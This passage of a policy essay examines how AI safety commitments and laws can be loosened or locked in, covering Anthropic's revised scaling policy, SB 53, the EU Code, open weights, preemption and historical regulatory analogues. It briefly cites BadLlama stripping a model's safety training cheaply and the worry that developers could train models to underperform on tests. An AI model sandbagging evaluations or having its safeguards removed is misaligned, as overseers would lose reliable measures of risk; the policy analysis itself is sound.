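Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later led the work on version 3.0. He argues that the early rules were badly aimed because the people who wrote them asked which safeguards would keep risk low in theory, but not whether a company could build them in time. The ASL-3 filters were difficult but achievable, and the policy led many parts of Anthropic to cooperate on them. The higher levels seemed to require protection from state-backed hackers within about two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that without pausing, perhaps for years.

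He also thinks such requirements distort judgment. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold would halt the company, employees have a reason to find that it hasn't. The evidence is often too ambiguous to counter that pressure. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping with weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

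Karnofsky expects that if a company paused alone, rivals close behind would treat the pause as an opportunity and policymakers would find the company alarmist. He accepts that a unilateral pause could someday be right, but doubts that anyone can specify the circumstances in advance. Anthropic (2026) adds in its announcement that governments have acted slowly, so the company cannot count on regulation to make its rivals follow.

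One of Anthropic's illustrations is a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes its highest security standard, SL5, as "currently not possible". But version 3.0 moved the less demanding SL4 to the recommendations, as Williams and Freund note, and the report's description of SL5 does not show that SL4 is also out of reach.

### Promises that change when they bind

Critics object that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can cancel the commitment when a pause comes due. Some say that Anthropic employees had repeatedly assured them the policy would bind the company. They had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned, but did not consider removing the if-then structure an adjustment. Anthropic's leaders also stood to gain financially from not pausing.

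Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency. A plan that is best when someone makes it may no longer be best when they have to carry it out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government that wants nobody to build on a flood plain may announce that it will never pay for flood defences there. If people build anyway, protecting their houses becomes the government's better choice. People can foresee this, so the announcement does not deter them.

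Suppose a promise to pause is worth 12 to an AI company because it attracts staff and reassures customers and regulators. Keeping the promise would lose the company 10, leaving a net gain of 2. But when the time comes to pause, the company already has the 12, so it will break the promise if doing so loses it only 3 in trust. Outsiders who understand this won't believe the promise, so the company gains nothing, when it could have gained 2 if it had been unable to change its mind.

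A promise is therefore credible only if its maker would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it, here more than 10. But a rule that nobody can change would also hold a company to a safeguard that turned out to be useless. The freedom to revise a policy has option value when the company learns something, but it undermines the policy when only the company's interests have changed. Outsiders can find these cases hard to tell apart, though some clues come from the timing of a change and from what the company does when its policy leaves it free to choose.

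### What the record supports

The timing of Anthropic's changes supports the critics. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before the standard first applied. On 10 February 2026, it wrote that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached its lower threshold for AI research, the ability to fully replace an entry-level researcher. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic removed both the threshold and the requirement. This left only a higher threshold, which Anthropic declared met in November.

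There may have been good reasons for each change, and Anthropic had published a report on its model's sabotage risk even though it judged the model had not crossed the lower threshold. Still, a policy gives outsiders little assurance if it is weakened shortly before it would become burdensome to follow.

Karnofsky's prediction about honesty also has some support. Anthropic declared the higher threshold met partly because of what it expected from future models, without waiting to see how they performed. The declaration did not require a pause in training, and Anthropic might have been slower to make it if it had. But the declaration appeared in a prospectus, and companies can be liable to investors for leaving important facts out of one. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website, so securities law may explain the declaration as much as the new policy does.

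His doubts about pausing alone look weaker for short delays. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve its alignment work. Dario Amodei called this delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI also slowed down without waiting for its rivals. Neither case shows that a company could stop for a year, and Anthropic's delay could not serve as a warning at the time because Amodei disclosed it only on 30 November.

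As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Two weeks would not be enough for an outside review comparable to METR's review of Anthropic's July models, which came out sixteen weeks after the date it assessed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, hopes to formalise such steps over time. He still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

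Anthropic can end these voluntary steps as freely as it began them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that the company sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it goes against its own interests. That seems fair, and it is why outsiders want commitments that do not depend on the company's judgment at the time.

OpenAI's slowdown is the best evidence that revisable promises have some value. OpenAI could have amended its framework in August but accepted the delay instead. However, it made that choice just after the Hugging Face breach, when weakening its rules would have looked especially bad. A company that reached a threshold in a quieter month might have amended its framework.

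Williams and Freund at first disliked version 3.0, mainly because it weakened the promise to pause, but they came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a commitment Anthropic would not have kept. Their argument is persuasive as a judgment on the old policy, but it assumes that the promise to pause had never been reliable, which was the critics' main point. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the risk reports.

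### Does the law forbid loosening or only expose it?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers, defined by compute and revenue thresholds, to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must review the framework every year, and if they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Each violation can cost a company up to $1 million.

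SB 53 lets a company replace a strict safety framework with a lax one as long as it explains why, and the law sets no standard for the explanation. Because the company has up to 30 days to publish the change, it could release a model under the looser rule before anyone outside knew about it. The law does forbid quietly ignoring the published framework, so a company that wants to escape a commitment lawfully has to change it openly. That requirement discourages companies from abandoning their commitments, but may not be a strong enough deterrent.

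Even this duty may not apply to the policies that people care about most. Anthropic addresses its legal duties through documents including a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. If only that document counts as its framework under SB 53, the company can rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy without California requiring a justification. It chose to explain version 3.0 at length. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so secretly breaking a voluntary policy could still be unlawful.

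The EU goes further through a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Companies can follow the Code to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office their safety framework, and any update to it, within five business days of confirming it. Each update must include a changelog explaining what changed and why. Signatories must reassess the framework at least once a year, and sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate.

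The Code also requires a signatory to keep its framework at least at the state of the art, and to go ahead with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. A company that deleted a safeguard and could no longer justify its risks would therefore break the Code, even if it made the change openly. But the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it can loosen the rule by loosening those criteria.

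The AI Office can object to a company's criteria for acceptable risk, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company may leave the Code, but it must then show another way of meeting the Act's requirements. The Code forbids some loosening in principle, but how much depends on whether the AI Office is willing to tell a company that its own criteria are wrong.

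## What happens when the permission is the part that cannot be changed?

The European Commission can fine a company that weakens its safety framework, but it cannot recall model weights that the company has already published. The permission is then permanent in practice, because changing the law would not retrieve the weights. Laws can also make a permission harder to withdraw by barring future restrictions, exempting products already on sale, or binding a country through a trade agreement. Legislators can still undo these permissions, though they may have to overcome opposition from companies that profit from them or break a promise to another country.

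### Published weights

If a government bans a model whose weights are already public, download sites and cloud providers will probably remove it and most businesses will stop using it. But someone who wants to use it for a crime can keep running a saved copy. A ban is therefore more effective against harm done in ordinary commerce, such as biased hiring decisions, than against deliberate misuse.

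The developer can't take the model back either. Many open models come with the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives users "perpetual" and "irrevocable" rights. Safeguards trained into the model offer limited protection, because users can train them out. *BadLlama* (Gade et al., 2023) reported doing this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. When Anthropic learned of the flaw in Fable 5, it could add a new filter on its own servers, but the developer of an open model can only publish a safer version and hope people switch to it.

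How much this matters depends on how close open models are to the best closed ones. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed the leading models by about three months on average. A month earlier, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones and found a larger gap in hacking and software engineering than in other subjects. The overall gap still seems to be a matter of months.

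Those months are useful because people can discover a danger in a closed model, which its developer can switch off, before an open model has the same ability. But METR took sixteen weeks to publish its review of Anthropic's July models. With a three-month gap, an open model of similar ability could be released before such a review was finished.

Advocates of open weights point to competition, independent research and privacy, since a hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to another company. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that many organisations don't want to depend on a supplier that can change a model or stop serving them. The June 2026 order against Anthropic illustrates the risk, since customers lost Fable 5 within hours, while a company running a downloaded model would have been unaffected. The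 permanence that makes open weights hard to regulate is therefore part of their value to users.

A developer could offer both kinds of protection in turn by running a model on its own servers for six months and then publishing the weights. This would keep the decision to publish reversible for six months and still give users a permanent copy in the end. The main difficulty is that developers in several countries publish strong open models, so a government that delays publication at home gains time only until a foreign developer releases something comparable.

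### Barring the states from making rules

In the United States, the main attempts to fix a permission by law have sought to limit state governments' power to regulate AI. On 22 May 2025, the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from enacting or enforcing AI regulations for ten years. The moratorium covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems in interstate commerce but exempted laws with criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

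Ordinary pre-emption replaces state laws with federal ones, whereas a moratorium suspends state power for a time without requiring any federal standard in its place (Center for American Progress, 2025). If a state had discovered a new danger in the second year of the moratorium, it would have had to wait eight years or persuade Congress to act.

The day after the vote, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued against such self-binding because AI might require urgent action at any point. But in *A Moving Target*, he also thought it was too early for comprehensive rules. The drafters of the EU's AI Act first focused on finished applications, then had to add rules for general-purpose models, and then saw developers shift towards models that do more of their computing after training. Leicht's two positions are consistent, because if nobody knows what AI will look like in three years, a lasting permission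 is as much of a gamble as a lasting restriction.

After the moratorium failed, President Trump turned to an executive order, issued on 11 December 2025, that sought a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted by the legal foundation WLF (2026). It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy, and states with "onerous" laws could lose some federal broadband money, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

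This order does not make a permission permanent. A president cannot repeal a state law by decree, so a state's AI law remains in force unless a court strikes it down, Congress overrides it or the state repeals it. A later president could also revoke the order unilaterally, as Trump did with President Biden's order on AI. The order may still discourage a state that needs the broadband money from passing an AI law.

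### Federal ceilings and federal floors

A federal law freezes permissions when it sets a ceiling on state rules, but not when it sets a floor. Suppose Congress required AI developers to undergo an outside audit every two years. If this were a floor, California could require an audit every year. If it were a ceiling, California could not, even after discovering that two years was too long. The Center for American Progress cites the Clean Air Act as an example of a floor, because federal standards set the minimum and states may adopt stronger protections.

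In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft contained many of the safety provisions already in state laws, with changes such as a different penalty structure, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Critics objected that the draft would replace "a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

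The three-year limit was a real safeguard, because the states would have regained their power unless supporters of the ceiling won a new vote to keep it. But three years is a long time in AI. If the length of task that models can complete kept doubling every four to seven months, it would grow by a factor of 35 to 512 before a state could respond.

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) replied that state attorneys general would also enforce the federal standard, so the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". State enforcement would help if federal officials neglected to enforce the rules, but not if the rules themselves were inadequate, because states can't enforce requirements that Congress didn't write.

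The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it as written. It wanted narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the pre-emption when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to Trahan's office, the bill would override state rules only on the catastrophic risks that the federal framework addresses, leaving states in charge of child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing. The narrower scope satisfied the advocacy group Public Knowledge. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, still objected to overriding state safeguards and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

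The July bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An unofficial summary, PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, defines that risk as harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. This power means the ceiling would lock in much less than the 2025 moratorium. The secretary could stop a dangerous model in days, on a clearer legal basis than the Commerce Department had in June. But if the secretary decided not to act, no state could act instead.

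The bill therefore sets a ceiling on rules about catastrophic risk but doesn't limit rules on the subjects it leaves to the states. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a separate bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

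### Products already on the market

Article 111 of the AI Act, as amended in 2026, exempts high-risk systems first sold before the requirements take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. For uses on the high-risk list, the requirements now take effect on 2 December 2027. The bans in Article 5 apply regardless of when a product came out.

The exemption also covers copies sold after the deadline. According to a recital (an explanatory note) in the amending law, as published by the Future of Life Institute, a company that has lawfully sold a single unit before the deadline can keep selling others of the same type and model without additional requirements or certification. A company that sells one copy of its recruitment software on 1 December 2027 could therefore sell ten thousand more in the following years, while a rival that starts two days later must meet all the requirements.

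This gives companies a reason to hurry. Suppose a company plans to launch in March 2028, when compliance would cost €300,000. If it can bring the launch forward to November 2027 for €50,000, it saves €250,000. Some of that €50,000 may reflect skipped testing.

The exemption also gives companies a reason not to improve the systems they already have. A company that finds its software rejects too many qualified applicants might have to redesign it, and a significant redesign would bring the system under the full requirements. Small fixes should be safe, because only significant changes count, but it is unclear whether retraining the software every few months is a significant change.

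The 16-month postponement of the high-risk requirements made the exemption larger. Under the original text, systems first sold after 2 August 2026 would have had to comply. Now, those first sold between that date and December 2027 can stay exempt indefinitely, as long as they keep the same design.

Article 111 may also weaken the Commission's power to add uses to the high-risk list. As the article is worded, if the Commission added a use in 2029, a system sold for that use since 2027 would be exempt unless its maker had changed the design significantly. For that system, authorities would have to rely on the Act's bans or on other law, such as data protection and product safety.

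The exemption sensibly spares companies from having to rebuild a lawful product the day the law changes, and protects customers who may depend on it. A temporary exemption would serve the same purpose, and the Act contains several. Makers of AI systems that generate images, audio, video or text had four extra months to start marking the output of existing systems as artificial. Developers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Only the high-risk systems sold to private customers have no final deadline.

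Only the law creates this permission, and reversing it would be fairly easy in practice. Parliament and the Council could set a final date for everyone, and most sellers could then update or withdraw their software.

### Trade agreements

A ratchet clause in a trade agreement makes some loosening permanent. The agreement first forbids certain restrictions on foreign companies, and each country then lists the existing restrictions it wants to keep. A country may amend a listed restriction later, but only if the new version is at least as open as the one it replaces. The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) and the EU's trade agreement with Canada both contain such a clause.

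Suppose a country lists a rule that foreigners may own no more than 49 percent of a data-centre company, and later raises the limit to 75 percent. If it then decides this was a mistake, the clause prevents it from returning to 49 percent without breaking the agreement, even though that limit was lawful when it signed and the government may have meant the increase as an experiment. Countries can avoid this by reserving the right to restrict a whole sector in future when they sign, if they foresee the need.

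The ratchet clause applies only to rules that breach specific trade duties, mainly rules that disadvantage foreign companies or limit their access to the market. A requirement that every developer, foreign or domestic, test its models for dangerous abilities would not normally be on the list. If the government relaxed that requirement, the clause would not prevent the government from restoring it.

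Limits on access to source code bear more directly on AI regulation. Under USMCA, a government may not require foreign companies to hand over a program's source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of selling the program. Regulators can still demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action. That exception suits a regulator that already suspects a particular product. It less clearly covers routine inspection of every model before release, which might reveal a danger that nobody suspected. Tests that only involve prompting a finished model don't need the source code.

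No trade tribunal appears to have ruled against an AI safety rule. It is harder to tell whether trade commitments have affected what governments propose. In *AI Regulation in the European Union and Trade Law* (2021), Kristina Irion warned that source-code clauses could restrict the EU's freedom to regulate AI. The AI Act allows authorities to see the source code of a high-risk system, but only when they need it to check compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. Trade commitments may have encouraged these conditions, but concern for trade secrets would also explain them. The clearest sign of influence comes from the United States, which in October 2023 stopped supporting source-code and data-flow proposals at the World Trade Organization, saying that Congress needed room to decide how to regulate technology.

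Treaty commitments are also easier to undo than the publication of model weights. A government facing a serious danger could invoke an exception for national security or public safety, break the treaty's terms and accept trade retaliation, or withdraw. USMCA, for instance, allows a country to withdraw on six months' notice.

### When the danger appears late

Permissions that last have real advantages, but all of them involve a bet that nobody will discover a serious danger later.

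| Permission | What fixes it | Who could still withdraw it | What withdrawal would leave in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Fact | Any government, but only on paper | Every saved copy |
| Bar on state AI laws | Law | Congress | Whatever companies released in the meantime |
| Exemption under Article 111 | Law | Parliament and the Council | Decisions the systems have already made about people |
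| Trade ratchet | Law | The country itself, at the price of retaliation or of leaving | Foreign investments already made |

One argument for lasting permissions is that they protect companies from political reversals. Obernolte and Trahan wrote in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government) that the framework must be durable enough to survive changes in Congress and administrations. The order against Anthropic shows why a company would want this. But a framework that durable may also stay in force after it is found to be wrong. A company's real complaint in June was that officials acted without giving a reason, and a law can require reasons and evidence without forbidding officials to act.

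Another compromise would be a permission that ends automatically when models pass a certain test. Leicht doubts that today's tests are good enough, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them. Legislators also get little credit for a law that does nothing until a later date.

The case for a single market is stronger. Different state laws raise costs, and a large state can end up setting the rules for smaller ones. Levine (2025), in *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, calls this the "Sacramento Effect", after California's capital. States enacted fewer than 100 of the more than 600 AI bills introduced in 2024, so the patchwork was smaller than the number of proposals suggested. A single market needs one rule, but that rule need not be permanent. The FRONTIER Act would be uniform on catastrophic risk and still let the Commerce Secretary stop a model, which is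 the combination the sponsors' own case requires. The sponsors promised developers a clear national standard in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026), but none of them argued that it should be impossible to tighten.

Uniformity does give up the chance that one state notices a problem first. Levine counts 18 states that had already made it a crime to create sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. The EU's ban on systems that generate such images began to apply only in December 2026. The comparison is imperfect because the states punish users, while the EU ban also covers the software's makers. Still, it suggests that fifty legislatures can respond to an unforeseen harm sooner than one.

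Investors have the most direct interest in permanence. Suppose a company can spend 100 on a data centre that will earn 130 over ten years. If the government withdrew permission halfway, the company would have earned 65 and lost 35. Ignoring interest, the company will not build if it thinks the chance of such a withdrawal is above 46 percent. A permanent permission would solve the problem, but so would a promise to pay the company 35 if the government withdraws permission halfway. The company could then build without risking its investment, and the government could still act on a danger it discovered in the fifth year.

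Such a promise would need limits. A company certain of compensation would have less reason to look for dangers in its own product, so the government should refuse to pay if the company knew about the danger or could easily have found it. Compensation is also useful only where stopping the company stops the harm. It would not help with an open model, because the developer cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

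## What happened in other fields that made one direction harder?

Long before AI, lawmakers wrote rules that were harder to loosen than to tighten. The US Congress did this for food additives, exports of fast computers and the energy use of home appliances. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, made it easy to tighten limits on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The science or the technology later changed in all four fields, so they offer some evidence of how such rules work when that happens.

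### Food additives that cause cancer

The Delaney Clause of 1958 bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving an additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however low the risk to people, as DLA Piper's *FDA bans Red Dye No. 3 under the Delaney Clause* (2025) explains. Under a nearly identical provision, which sets no minimum dose, a colouring that people swallow is unsafe if the FDA finds it to "induce cancer in man or animal".

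For health risks other than cancer, the FDA considers how much of a substance people consume and asks whether there is "a reasonable certainty of no harm". For cancer, one sound study finding that a substance causes it is enough for a ban, and later studies that find no effect cannot outweigh it. New evidence about cancer can therefore easily turn a permission into a ban, but can hardly ever lift a ban.

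Regulators tried to make exceptions for tiny risks, but the courts stopped them. In 1987, a federal appeals court refused to let the FDA approve a colouring whose cancer risk the agency considered trivial. It held that Congress had meant the Delaney Clause, which bans additives that cause cancer, to be "extraordinarily rigid". In 1992, another court applied the same reasoning to pesticides that the Environmental Protection Agency wanted to keep on the market.

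Meanwhile, chemists had become able to detect much smaller residues. In the 1950s they could typically detect a pesticide in food at parts per million, and by the 1990s often at parts per billion or less. The clause therefore came to cover residues that no laboratory could have found in 1958, much as a fixed compute threshold covers more models as training budgets grow. In 1996, Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause and applied the "reasonable certainty" standard to them.

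The clause still applies to colourings, including Red No. 3, a dye that US law had allowed in food since 1907. In 1990, the FDA concluded that the dye caused thyroid tumours in male rats and ended its use in cosmetics, but left its approval for food in place. The agency revoked that approval only in January 2025, after a petition from consumer groups. Food companies have until 15 January 2027 to stop using the dye, and makers of medicines that are swallowed have until 18 January 2028.

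In the order, published on govinfo, the FDA agreed with the dye's defenders on nearly every scientific point. The tumours arose through a hormonal mechanism specific to rats, and did not appear in mice, gerbils, dogs or female rats. The highest human exposure was 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, while 35.8 milligrams per kilogram a day had no observed effect on the rats' thyroid hormones. The FDA called this a 210-fold margin, although 35.8 divided by 0.25 is about 143. The FDA concluded that the dye met the ordinary safety standard, but that as a matter of law it "must revoke" the approval.

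Despite the strict rule, 35 years passed between the finding and the ban. The clause set no deadline, and officials who think a ban is pointless have little reason to hurry.

An AI law could go wrong in a similar way if it banned every model that ever gave a dangerous answer in testing. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 100,000 attempts. A tester who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 1 percent chance of seeing one, while a tester who makes a million will almost certainly see one. As testing improved, the law would ban models that were no more dangerous than before. Rare failures may matter more in AI, however, because an attacker can repeat a request until it works, whereas a very small dose of a dye carries very little risk. A mistaken ban would also do more harm in AI, because food companies can use another dye, but a general-purpose model has many uses that a replacement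 might not serve as well.

### Export limits on fast computers

In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of fast computers to about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Officials measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In November 1997, Congress required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending these countries a computer above 2,000 MTOPS. If Commerce or another designated agency objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence.

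The president could change the 2,000 figure, but a new figure took effect only 180 days after the president sent Congress a report justifying it. The report had to cover the availability of such computers from other countries, all their significant military uses and how those uses affected national security. The president could add a country to the list at once but could remove one only after 120 days, and could not remove China or Russia, according to the amended text of the law in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*.

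The waiting period applied whether a president lowered or raised the figure. But computers kept getting faster, so presidents only wanted to raise it, and in practice the waiting period delayed only changes that loosened the rule.

Ordinary computers soon passed the limit. *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists a single Motorola G4 chip at 2,469 MTOPS and an AMD Athlon at 2,130 by October 1999. President Clinton had announced an increase to 6,500 in July, but according to The White House (2000) it took effect only on 23 January 2000. The administration announced the next increase nine days later.

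| New notification limit (MTOPS) | Announced | In force |
|---|---|---|
| 6,500 | July 1999 | 23 January 2000 |
| 12,500 | 1 February 2000 | 14 August 2000 |
| 28,000 | August 2000 | February 2001 |
| 85,000 | January 2001 | 20 March 2001 |

A statement reproduced by Acronym, a disarmament institute, shows that the administration announced the 28,000 MTOPS limit before the 12,500 limit was in force. The 28,000 limit lasted only a few weeks, because the next one took effect on 20 March, according to the rule on vLex. In a 1999 briefing published by the Commerce Department's BXA, the forerunner of BIS, an official said it was "simply not practical" to control computers below 6,500 MTOPS, such as ordinary business servers.

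The July 1999 announcement shows that much of the delay came from the statute. The president also raised the separate licence limit for civilian buyers from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS, and that change took effect without the 180-day wait (Federal Register, 1999).

In 1999, President Clinton promised to work with Congress to cut the waiting period to one month (Clinton 1999, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). The Senate voted 86 to 11 in July 2000 to cut it to 60 days (*Senate Relaxes Computer Export Regulations*, Disarmament Diplomacy, 2000), and the change became law that October. Shortening the wait took 15 months, during which the administration announced two more increases.

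The delay probably did limited damage to trade. Between November 1997 and August 1999, the government approved exports of 4,092 computers to the restricted countries, and only 141 of them needed a licence. For most of the others, the notification process took about ten days.

The delay also did little to improve the decisions. GAO found that the 1999 report to Congress had not assessed the effect on national security. Its associate director told a Senate committee that officials had relied on what manufacturers said they would soon mass-produce, not on actual sales (Johnson 2000, in *Export Controls*). The August 2000 report covered only 22 of 172 known military uses, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). When President Bush raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002, the government named ten companies that would soon sell such computers, but GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found only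 one that did. Congress had required a waiting period and a report, but the new limit took effect even if the report was inadequate.

GAO also judged the controls ineffective. People had linked ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit announced in August 2000. Clusters were harder to operate than a single fast machine, and a 2001 Defense Department analysis did not consider them equivalent. But the United States generally left the parts uncontrolled, so a buyer who could not import a fast computer could often assemble a cluster instead. Foreign competition was a smaller problem, at least at first. A 1998 review summarised in GAO's *Export Controls* found that the restricted countries could not get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions.

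MTOPS was also a poor measure because it depended heavily on a chip's clock rate and did not account for how quickly a computer could retrieve data from memory. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that a 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense Departments had already called it a poor basis for controls. Officials did not replace it until about a decade later. Even then, GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the government had not fully justified its new limit.

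These limits resemble today's compute thresholds more closely than the other cases do, but they differ in two important ways. A threshold on training compute counts total operations, so a company cannot avoid it by spreading the work over slower machines. The old limit only needed to rise, but a compute threshold may need to fall as companies learn to train capable models with less computation. A waiting period like the one Congress set in 1997 would then delay tightening.

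### Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* of 1987 first required countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans, from 1986 levels by the end of the 1990s. The original treaty also let the parties cancel this cut by a two-thirds vote, as long as the majority accounted for two-thirds of total consumption.

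The parties can also "adjust" the limits on any listed substance after reviewing the science. They try to reach consensus but can decide by a two-thirds vote. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice, under a provision quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. Adjustments don't need ratification, but controlling a new substance requires an amendment, which takes effect only after enough countries have ratified it and binds only those that do.

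The asymmetry is therefore mainly between listed and unlisted substances. Adjustments have nearly always tightened the limits, but the treaty does not require them to.

Scientists learned soon after 1987 that ozone loss was worse than negotiators had assumed. In London in June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol replaced its 50 percent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. This change took effect about eight months later, on 7 March 1991, according to *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). An amendment agreed at the same meeting, which added new chemicals, took more than 25 months to take effect, in August 1992.

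In November 1992, the parties brought the phase-out forward to 1996 for developed countries. The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* confirms that this adjustment was binding on all parties and took effect the following September. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists further adjustments in 1995, 1997 and later. Countries have since ended nearly all production of the chemicals first listed, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by around the middle of this century.

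The parties can correct the weight the treaty gives each chemical, as well as the limits. The weights reflect how much ozone each chemical destroys, and in 1995 the parties lowered the weight for methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6 (*Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*). They also exempted its use in quarantine from the limits, so a country could keep fumigating cargo for pests while cutting other uses.

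The quick procedure could not be used for chemicals the treaty did not already list. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases. Adding HFCs to the treaty required an amendment, which countries agreed to in 2016 and which came into force in 2019. The AI Act's high-risk list has a similar gap, because the Commission can add uses only within eight existing areas.

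The Montreal Protocol also succeeded partly because few companies made CFCs, substitutes arrived quickly, and richer countries paid poorer ones to switch. AI regulators have fewer of these advantages. A tonne of CFC-11 destroys as much ozone today as it would have in 1987, whereas a model can become more capable when given better tools. Governments can also measure chemical production directly, but they have no agreed unit for dangerous capability, so it is unclear what an AI treaty would adjust.

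### Appliances that may not become less efficient

The US Energy Department sets minimum efficiency standards for appliances such as refrigerators and water heaters. Since 1987, an "anti-backsliding" clause has prohibited it from raising a product's maximum allowed energy use or lowering its required efficiency, whatever the evidence. To tighten a standard, the department must show that the new one is technologically feasible and that its benefits exceed its burdens, as the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in August 2026. The clause is stricter than the AI Act's condition that some changes must not reduce the overall level of protection, which allows one requirement to be dropped if others provide the same protection.

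The Appliance Standards Awareness Project, which campaigns for the standards, estimates that the programme saved energy equal to 6.5 percent of total US consumption in 2024. Better technology made this possible by making efficient appliances cheaper, so the department rarely needed to weaken a standard.

Opponents of the standards have looked for ways around the anti-backsliding clause. In 2018, an advocacy group asked the department to create a separate class for dishwashers that finish in under an hour, because a new class could start with a looser standard. The department did so in 2020. According to a brief from the South Carolina Attorney General, it later repealed the change, partly because it had concluded that the looser rules broke the clause. In 2024, the Fifth Circuit found the repeal arbitrary. According to the Utah Attorney General, the court held that the department had ignored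 evidence that its standards made people use more energy and water, and had relied too heavily on its view that the looser rules were invalid. The ruling did not settle how far the department can use new classes to avoid the clause.

In May 2025, the department proposed to rescind some standards outright and argued that the clause allowed this. It also argued, reasonably, that a standard can make economic sense when officials adopt it and stop making sense later. Legal Planet (2025), a law blog, replied that the statute treats an "amended" standard as a stricter one and offers no way to petition for a weaker one. The blog also defended the clause on the grounds that a manufacturer that expects a standard to last has more reason to redesign its products and less reason to lobby.

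The clause, which makes loosening harder, does not bind Congress. In 2025 Congress cancelled four of the department's rules under the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority in each chamber overturn a recent regulation if the president agrees. ServiceMag's *A Year After DOE's Efficiency Rollback, Four Rules Are Gone for Good* points out that the department may not replace a cancelled rule with one that is substantially the same. It would need a new law to do that, so the cancellations also make tightening harder.

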